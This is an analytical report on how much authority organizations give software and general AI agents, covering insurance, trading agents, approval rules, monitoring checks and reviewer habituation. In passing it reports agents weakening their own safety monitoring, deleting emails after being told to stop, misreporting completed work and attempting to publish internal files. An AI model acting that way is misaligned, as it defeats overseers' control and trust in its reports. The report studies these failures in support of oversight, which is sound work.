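*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a good reason for the caution. One faulty AI system can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and insurers have little history from which to estimate how often that happens. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10,000 claim, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $1.3 million. If all the companies rely on the same model and a fault affects them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the $100 million loss could bankrupt the insurer.

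Other insurers have tried to price the risk:

- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) audits AI agents by trying to make them fail, and offers insurance whose price reflects how safe they are (Fortune (2025) reported on its launch).
- Cowbell sells a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. It covers agents that exceed their authorized scope or act "without required approval", as Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports.
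- Armilla generally pays for a decline in performance, for example if a chatbot's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, and is unlikely to cover a single mistake, according to The Stack.

Insurance that explicitly covers AI can pay very little. The Stack reports that a $5 million policy for professional errors might pay only $25,000 for AI problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies are designed for intrusions, so they may not apply if a company's own agent deletes records with a valid password.

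Insurers had no common practice for covering AI by autumn 2026. In September, most of their policies still didn't mention it (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). In October, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A study by AIUC found that insurers may have to pay for AI agents' errors without having priced in that risk (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC sells a remedy, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

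Insurance can't explain the older part of the pattern, because relays and trading software acted alone long before insurers wrote AI exclusions. These exclusions may give companies a new reason to keep people in charge of messages, but there is no good evidence yet that they have led companies to change their approval rules.

### Authority among people

Organizations with the same software may still automate different tasks, because their managers have different interests. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2019), in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority*, model a firm with an established division and a new one, such as a carmaker's petrol and electric divisions. The firm must choose how strongly to favour the new division, a number d. The established division does best if d is 0. The new one does best if d equals θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A division's chance of high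 productivity is

**P(high) = 1 − (best value of d for that division − actual d)²**

Only the new division's manager knows θ, but he cares more about his own division than about the other. The executive can decide with less information or delegate the decision to the biased manager.

In this model, an automated task produces the same output whatever d is. So an executive who keeps the decision will automate the new division, to depend less on information she doesn't have. One who delegates the decision will automate the established division, to protect it from the manager's bias.

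More automation also gives the executive more reason to keep the decision herself. The equations imply that, without automation, she should delegate if the manager values a dollar of the other division's profit at more than 33 cents of his own. If the firm can automate half of one division's tasks, she should delegate only if he values that dollar at more than 40 cents.

In a version for marketing researchers, Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2021) advise decentralized firms to automate routine work, such as mailing promotional material, and centralized firms to automate work that needs judgement, such as sales forecasts. By the same logic, a head office that distrusts its branches might automate replies to customers to stop local managers from promising discounts.

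The model is about how executives and managers share authority, not whether a person should approve a machine's actions. It is also theoretical, with no data on real firms. Still, it gives a reason to expect that two companies could treat the same email differently even if they agreed about every risk.

Habit may have a similar effect. France's grid operator lets local automatic controllers switch about half of its shunt reactors, whereas Spain's operators were still switching theirs by hand in 2025, although the device and the physics are the same. The two grids may have had different needs, but Spain may also have kept manual switching simply because it had worked until then.

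### Nine cases compared

The table sets six explanations against nine cases. In every column after the second, "yes" is a reason to let software act alone.

| Case | Does software act alone? | Easy to undo? | Can people see it in time to stop it? | Easy to verify? | Reputational harm small next to direct loss? | Too fast for review? | Bounded action set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
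| Protective relays | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manual shunt reactors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Card blocking | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless taxis | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Delivery notices | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
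| Individual customer replies | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Press statements | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| **Matches, out of 9** | | **7** | **4** | **7** | **6** | **5.5** | **8** |

A column gets one point for each answer that matches the second column's, and half a point when only one of the two answers is "partly". For driverless taxis, "partly" means they may drive alone only on approved roads. For customer replies, it means chatbots often answer on their own, while agents that write in an employee's name usually don't.

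Having a bounded set of actions best matches where organizations let machines act alone, and the shunt reactors are the only exception. Reversibility and verifiability come next. Observability matches worst, because relays act alone even though people can't watch them decide, while press statements don't go out automatically even though people can easily read them first. Speed explains relays, market making and card blocking well, but it doesn't explain cooling or delivery notices.

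The lead is fragile because the answers are judgements, and changing two of them would erase it. If customer replies counted as unbounded and card blocking as easy to verify, a bounded action set and verifiability would both score 7.5. The nine cases also include well-known systems and cases picked because they seemed to challenge an explanation. They are not a random sample, and nine others might produce a different order.

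The factors also tend to occur together. For example, a task with few possible actions is easier to test, and therefore usually easier to verify. Market making has a "yes" in five of the six columns and press statements have a "no" in five, so those two rows barely help distinguish the explanations.

A task may also become bounded partly because an organization has already decided to automate it. Companies wrote templates for delivery notices so that software could send them, and Google narrowed the cooling system's operating range when it handed over control.

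## How much authority do general agents have now?

A general agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do on a website, from ordering shoes to closing a bank account, so nobody can list all its possible actions in advance. The companies that build agents have to decide which actions need approval. Some have published their rules since 2025, and Anthropic has also measured what its customers' agents do in practice.

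### A sample of a million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' software that runs on Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could do substantial harm. Autonomy is high if the agent seems to work independently and low if it seems to follow explicit instructions.

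Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure is probably too high. The researchers checked a selection of calls by hand and found that when Claude said a call involved no person, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. Claude could also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

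The 0.8% is easy to misread because it is a share of calls, not tasks. Suppose an agent makes 124 searches and edits in each task before it emails a customer. Only one call in 125, or 0.8%, is irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible action.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table gives six groups that scored high for either autonomy or risk.

| Task | Autonomy | Risk |
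|---|---|---|
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Agents traded cryptocurrency and sent meeting reminders with almost the same autonomy, which doesn't fit the idea that organizations let machines trade but not write. But a reminder usually goes to people who already know about the meeting, so it is more like a delivery notice than a letter to a supplier. Anthropic also can't tell whether anyone executed the trades, and some of the calls may have come from simulations.

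Agents have less autonomy in the riskier tasks in the table, but these tasks are extreme cases and there are exceptions. One group, in which agents hid code that would steal access keys, scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk. Anthropic believes many calls of this kind were security tests.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it around 750 times.

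Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Most turns were short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Bainbridge's warning that people can't keep watching for rare faults applies much more to these long turns.

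A person appeared to be involved in 87% of the customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. The reverse would be true if people demanded approval because a task was difficult. The time that approvals take probably explains some of the difference, because it grows with the number of steps. At ten seconds per approval, a person would need 50 minutes to approve every step of a 300-step task.

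### Software that approves software

Anthropic has since made human approval the exception in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that from 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans would use an automated check by default. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. If it can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would also become the default in most of its Claude apps.

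One reason for the change was that users approved 97% of the requests they saw. Most requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic tested whether people notice the dangerous ones. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

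Such a low catch rate can reverse the decision rule's result. In the first section's example, the reviewer caught three-quarters of the agent's mistakes, and each $2 review of an email saved $6. A reviewer who caught 13.6% would save only $1.09 per $2 review, so the agent should send the email without asking.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic has an interest in selling an agent that runs for longer. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This supports the experiment's result, but users could choose between the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

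The result may not carry over to emails. Claude Code users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for single actions, so they seem to pay more attention when there is something to judge. An email is more like a plan, because it is in ordinary language and the user usually knows what it should say.

### Rules for emails, purchases and trades

When OpenAI released its browsing agent, Operator, in January 2025, it gave the agent less authority over share trades than over emails. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent had to ask before it sent an email, completed a purchase or deleted a calendar event. It was not supposed to buy or sell shares at all, even if the user agreed. Trading firms do the opposite and let software trade shares on its own.

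OpenAI based these rules on how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Shares in a busy market are easy to resell, so the potential harm was probably the main concern. Operator worked from screenshots and sometimes misread long strings of characters. If it misread an order and bought 1,000 shares instead of 100, no cap designed for the agent would have stopped the purchase. OpenAI's usage policy also treated automated stock trading as a regulated activity with serious consequences, so legal risk may have played a part.

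Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the agent on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to request. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious. They included an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

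Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, still had to ask the user before sending an email or making a purchase. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that in tests it asked before every financial transaction and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. OpenAI also trained it to refuse transfers between financial accounts, although it refused only 89% of the high-stakes financial tasks in one test. If the user left the page while the agent was browsing in an email or bank account, the agent paused.

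OpenAI's help page for the product also advised users against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". Such a request gives the agent a goal without limiting what it may do to reach it. OpenAI's products still include approvals, and the company lists a help page on when dots, one of its newer products, need the user's approval.

OpenAI's 2025 rules list kinds of action, whereas Anthropic's 2026 check judges each action by its likely effects. A list is predictable, but it treats a trivial email the same as a disastrous one. The check can take more of the context into account, such as whether code is going to a private site or a public one, where a routine upload can become a leak. In one incident at Anthropic, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public site. The check blocked this and prompted the user for next steps.

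Anthropic's announcement contains no separate rule for emails or purchases. An email to a supplier is irreversible and goes outside the company, which are two of the check's reasons to block an action, but the user may have asked for exactly that email. OpenAI's list makes it easier for a user to know in advance which emails will go out without approval.

### Agents with brokerage accounts

On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect general agents to its trading platform. Robinhood (2026) describes a separate account for the agent, which can use only the money the customer deposits there. Customers get a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. The agent can choose the shares as well as place the orders. This is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent acts and then informs the customer.

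The deposit caps the loss even if nobody is monitoring the agent, provided the agent can't borrow, sell short or write options. That condition matters more as the service expands beyond shares. Robinhood started with shares only and added options shortly afterwards, with cryptocurrency next, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Other financial companies, including Public, SoFi and Coinbase, introduced similar products between March and June.

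Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents. The customer sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each purchase. For share trades, Robinhood says that agents will, "when appropriate", show customers a preview of orders they request. Customers may therefore get to review the trades they request but not those the agent initiates.

A professional trading firm has a risk team to monitor its software, but Robinhood customers have to monitor their agents themselves, using a phone. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents, and that customers bear all the risk of their orders. It also warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so a customer may press the disconnect button too late. The market access rule limits the orders a broker may send to an exchange, but it doesn't protect a customer from a poor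 choice of shares.

A deposit protects the customer's other money, but not the money in the account. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. The owner can't offset a transfer with an opposite trade and has to persuade the recipient to return the money. This may be why OpenAI's agents could make purchases with the user's approval but were supposed to refuse account transfers.

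### Who answers for the agent?

In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. They asked whether the SEC had approved the products and whether it required safeguards, such as limits on funding and order size or procedures for approving trades. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when the customer uses a third party's agent, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser.

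Several questions were about the market as a whole. If many agents learn from similar data, they might all sell at once, and limits on each customer's deposit would not prevent that. A thousand customers with $2,000 each can lose at most $2 million in total, but their orders can still push down the price for everyone else.

The members of Congress asked for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. In May, before Robinhood's launch, SEC chair Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. As elmerdata.ai points out, this doesn't settle who is responsible when the broker provides the account, another company provides the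 agent, and the customer connects them, because it isn't clear which of them has deployed the tool.

FINRA had warned brokers about agents earlier in the year. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists the risks that an agent will act without a person's approval, go beyond what the user intended, or reach a result through so many steps that nobody can trace it. It adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. The warning created no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules still apply to brokers that use agents.

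### What companies allow their own agents

Companies that built agents for their own staff and customers in 2025 mostly gave them little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in use or being piloted. Of the 60 systems for which they had data on this question, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

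The number of steps is a rough measure of authority, because an agent can send an email in a single step. The interviews give a better idea of the limits. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict automated tests.

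Speed was rarely a reason to skip review. About two-thirds of the systems for which builders gave a figure could take minutes or longer to respond, so a short wait for approval would often have done little harm. Reliability was a bigger concern. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, but the team with the insurance agent discovered some errors only after they had caused financial losses or delayed a patient's approval. Teams whose agents dealt with outsiders used particularly strict workflows that required approval at critical steps.

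Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and events, and they caution against treating their percentages as estimates for all agents. The data are also more than a year old, and agents can now complete much longer tasks. Companies may have relaxed their limits since then, as Anthropic did for Claude Code.

### Trading within a cap, asking before writing

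The authority given to general agents partly follows the older pattern, but it depends less on the kind of action than on whether the action is capped. The table compares the published rules.

| Action | Product | Must a person approve it? | Is the loss capped for the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share trade | Operator (2025) | Not allowed at all | No |
| Share trade | Robinhood's agent account (2026) | No | Yes, by the deposit |
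| Shop purchase | Operator and ChatGPT agent (2025) | Yes | No |
| Shop purchase | Robinhood's agent card (2026) | Only if the customer wants to | Yes, by a spending limit |
| Change to code | Claude Code (2026) | Usually not | Partly, by an automated check |
| Email | Operator and ChatGPT agent (2025), Mistral's Work | Yes | No |

Share trades and shop purchases each appear twice, and both times the agent has more authority where there is a cap. This is better evidence for the capped-loss explanation than a comparison of trades with emails, because the action stays the same. But other differences could also explain the extra authority. The products with caps are more than a year newer than Operator, and AI models improved a great deal in that time. Robinhood also earns money from its customers' activity while they bear the losses, so it has less reason than they do to insist on approval.

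The company that develops an agent and the company whose service the agent uses can now both set rules for the same action. For example, a customer might connect an agent to a work mailbox and a Robinhood account holding $2,000. Robinhood will accept the agent's trades without approval, but the developer may have told the agent to ask first. If the developer follows Robinhood's approach to trades and Mistral's approach to emails, the agent can spend the whole $2,000 on shares without asking but must ask before it emails a supplier.

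That combination is reasonable if the email could do more damage. A careless sentence might commit the customer's employer to a $50,000 order, and an email account has no deposit that would limit the loss. The rule makes less sense for meeting reminders, which agents in Anthropic's sample already seemed to send with little human direction.

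## What should be in place before a general agent acts alone?

Relays and trading software have acted without approval for decades, but they are special-purpose systems. Their record is a poor guide to whether a company should give a general agent the same freedom.

### Why the older record doesn't transfer

The set of actions a general agent can take is open-ended. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. An agent that has 20 tools and takes ten steps can use them in about 10 trillion different sequences, before counting the inputs it could give each tool. Google's software could check any combination of cooling settings against temperature limits, but no single limit covers everything an office agent might do.

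A good record on one task is also weak evidence about another. Suppose an agent has made 2,970 calendar entries and 30 refunds without an error. The whole record of 3,000 changes suggests an error rate below 0.1%, but the refunds alone show only that the error rate for refunds is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, therefore treats an AI system as unproven on every type of task it hasn't yet done, regardless of its general abilities.

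Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and emails new bank details to an office agent. The agent updates the supplier's record, a change that takes seconds to reverse. A week later, it pays a genuine invoice from that supplier for the right amount. Each step passes its own check, but the money goes to the fraudster.

Copies of one model tend to repeat the same error. If 40 clerks read a new discount policy, a few may misunderstand it, but 40 copies of one model could all misunderstand it in the same way. A second copy is also a weak check on the first. Suppose an agent gets 2% of invoices wrong. If a reviewing agent's mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's and it misses one error in ten, 0.2% of invoices go out wrong. If it tends to repeat the first agent's misreading and misses eight in ten, 1.6% do. Unsuitable relay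 settings also caused repeated failures in Spain, but engineers can look up and correct a setting, while nobody can look up how a model will interpret next month's discount policy.

### Authority by action and consequence

This suggests granting an agent authority for one kind of action at a time, with limits based on what a mistake could do. Permission to pay invoices of up to $5,000 that match an order is narrow enough to test and enforce, while permission to "handle finance" is too broad because it covers both reading a balance and emptying the account.

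Trust in the agent as a whole is not a good basis for giving it authority either, and people often seem to treat trust and authority as separate. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 people judged answers to questions about short videos, believing the answers came from an AI system. After each answer, they rated their trust and said how they would use the system for a similar task. They chose to use it and check its output in 58.7% of the 392 trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. When their trust was high, they still kept control in 79.3% of trials.

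The participants were mostly engineering students, and they only said what they intended to do with a future task, without actually handing one over. Checking a short video also takes little effort. People might delegate more if checking took an hour.

Software practitioners also decide on an agent's requests case by case. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. An agent can have permission for an action that the task doesn't call for, so permissions alone don't keep it to what the user intended.

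*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to use software to control which actions an agent may take alone. The system first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows those on an approved list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules of this kind, with disappointing results. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in a third group set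 their own rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

People who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

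Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted calling the airport to confirm a flight as going too far, but all 31 people in the third group whom the agent asked about it approved. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A rule prevents harm by itself only if it settles whether the agent may act. It is hard to choose a plain "allow" or "never" for "spend money", because that covers both the airport ride a user requested and a lounge pass nobody mentioned. Rules that specify an amount and a recipient might be easier to decide in advance, though Yan didn't test any.

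Software also has to recognize which rule applies. Yan built a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by consequence, based on their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. For the most dangerous actions, it is safer not to give the agent the tool.

### Seven safeguards

Companies can make an action safer to delegate by changing the conditions that explain why older machines have authority.

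| Safeguard | How it works | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and staging | The agent prepares a message or change where it doesn't yet affect anyone | Reversibility and verifiability |
| Delayed sending | A message waits before it leaves the company | Reversibility |
| Spending cap | The bank refuses payments above a set amount | Capped losses |
| Narrow credentials | The agent's account reaches only certain records, recipients and functions | Bounded action set |
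| Automatic checks | Software compares an action with the company's records before it takes effect | Verifiability and speed |
| Logs outside the agent's reach | The bank, database or mail server records what happened | Observability |
| Stop control | A person or a program cuts off the agent's access | Observability |

None of these addresses reputational harm directly, though a list of permitted recipients limits how many people an agent can offend.

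All seven should work even if the agent misreads its instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. A limit that exists only as an instruction depends on how the agent weighs it against everything else it has read. A company should therefore run its monitoring and stop control from an account the agent can't change.

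Users often rely on instructions to control agents, even though agents sometimes ignore them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled delegated work in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 types. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common type, at 13.0%. Yet when they asked 73 experienced users how they would prevent failures, the most common answer was to change the agent's instructions.

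Logs need to come from the systems an agent acts on, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In 10.3% of the failures, an agent misreported what it had done. One user learned that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported updating it. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short video replays.

A company can make delayed sending more useful by releasing a few messages first. If the agent has drafted emails to 500 customers, the company could send 20 and hold the rest for a day. If a mistake in the text costs $40 per customer and one of the 20 complains before the rest go out, the company loses $800 instead of $20,000.

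### Staging and its limits in a healthcare practice

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice's notes, scheduling and payroll. She couldn't have written the software herself, and she couldn't realistically control it by reading all the code.

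Instead, she controlled what the agents' work could affect. She approved the plan for each feature before an agent wrote it. Automated tests and a separate reviewing agent then checked the code, and she tried the result on a private staging system. Nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents could not access the live data. She also decided which lessons from past work the agents would carry into later sessions.

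This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly, but less well for hidden functions such as backups. Some monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 60 of 100 checks passed and 40 never started, it would show 100%.

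The most serious incident came from a monitor with authority to act. It misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted repairs, which disrupted the practice's operations. Automatic checks also act alone, so they need limits too. Organizations can usually let them pause an action and alert someone, because a mistaken pause tends to do less damage than a mistaken repair.

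The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed, so she had faults deliberately introduced to see whether the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with 84 items from outside security guidance and found that the checks covered 69. This doesn't show that the software was secure, and the study included only one operator, who helped design the process she was describing. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

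### An office agent with four jobs

Imagine a company with an agent that schedules meetings, answers customers, pays invoices and edits a database. It could set the following rules:

| Job | The agent acts alone | A person approves | The agent has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule meetings | Times and places for colleagues and known contacts, using a template | Any other text, and meetings with new contacts | Private calendar entries |
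| Answer customers | Order status, opening hours and published terms | Complaints, refunds above $50, and anything about injury, death or legal claims | Records of customers other than the one writing |
| Pay invoices | Up to $5,000, if the invoice matches an order | Larger or mismatched invoices, and suppliers with recently changed bank details | Changing bank details |
| Edit the database | One record at a time, with the old value saved | Changes to many records, after a trial on a copy | Deleting records or backups |

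Every job appears in all three columns, so the domain doesn't determine the rules. The agent has more freedom to pay a $4,000 invoice than to answer a complaint about a $30 kettle, because software can match an invoice to an order but can't easily check an apology.

The $5,000 limit comes from the decision rule, under which the agent should act alone when (p_m − p_r) × L < c. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of matching invoices wrong, and 0.2% would still be wrong after a clerk's review. Suppliers return most mistaken payments, so the company loses an average of 20% of the invoice amount per error. A review costs $3. For an invoice of amount A, the agent should pay without asking when

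**(0.005 − 0.002) × 0.2 × A < 3**

The left side is 0.0006 × A, so the limit is $5,000. The limit would fall to $3,000 if the clerk caught every error, or to $1,000 if suppliers returned nothing.

Invoices from suppliers with new bank details need a different calculation, because a fraudster won't return the money. Suppose the agent would wrongly pay 2% of them, a phone call to the supplier reduces that to 0.5%, and the call costs $15. The call is then worthwhile for invoices above $1,000. But if the company skips the call for smaller invoices, fraudsters may notice and send invoices for $990, which would raise the error rate that the calculation assumed was fixed. The company should therefore phone about every change of bank details, using a number it already had on file.

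The rule also doesn't account for the chance of one very bad day. If the agent normally pays 100 invoices a day, worth $100,000 in total, and a fault makes it pay each one twice, the company sends out an extra $100,000. A daily cap of $120,000 would still allow $60,000 in duplicate payments, because half of what the agent pays before reaching the cap would be duplicates. A check that rejects repeated invoice numbers would stop the first duplicate payment.

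Before giving the agent this authority, the company could have it prepare payments for a clerk to approve. About 600 carefully checked invoices without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.5%. At 100 invoices a day, that takes six working days. Checking as many emails to suppliers, at five a day, would take six months, and people might disagree about which emails contained an error.

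### What approvals catch and what they miss

These rules still send some actions to a person, so they depend partly on how carefully that person looks. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

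Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their work with fewer comments would be reasonable.

Prompts can also be too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 of which involved problems with user review. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a script doesn't show which files the script will delete. A better prompt would be "Delete 4,000 customer records; last night's backup works". Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making clear whether an action can be undone.

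*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to approve a whole plan once instead of each step. Claude Code users do seem to read plans more carefully than requests for single actions. But in 11.5% of the failures Mittal and colleagues found, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed on with the user, so someone or something still has to check the agent's actions against the plan.

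An approval prompt doesn't help if the agent is responsible for asking and fails to ask. Consequential actions taken without asking made up 4.2% of the failures in the Reddit posts, while needless asking made up 1.2%. People are more likely to complain online about a lost database than an extra click, so these figures don't prove that agents ask too rarely. Survey participants rated needless asking as one of the least serious failures. They also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, which is a reason to have the bank or the database enforce the approval step.

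Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, which they believe push people out of the loop. Users approve by reflex and gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of good work and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

The feedback into training is more speculative than the rest, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines only return results for people to evaluate, while agents ask people to authorize actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply is plausible when an agent takes hundreds of steps, but less convincing when a clerk approves ten invoices a day.

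Some of their remedies don't depend on the reviewer staying alert. Companies can rotate reviewers, give them breaks, and make sure whoever approves a piece of work doesn't benefit from it. They can also plant known errors among the agent's actions to see how many a reviewer catches.

Planting errors would let a company estimate the share of errors a reviewer catches, which the decision rule needs and companies rarely know. In the first section's email example, a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors saves about 0.02 × 0.6 × $400 = $4.80 per review. Each review costs $2, so the company should keep the approval step. If the reviewer catches only three, the saving falls to $1.20, less than the review costs, and the company should improve the review or drop it. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate, and the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes.

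### Asking too often or letting go too soon

Some people will find the office agent's rules too strict. A company gets little from an agent that can do a day's work in an hour if the agent spends most of the day waiting for approval. On this view, requiring approval for everything also gives the company no real control once people start to approve requests without reading them.

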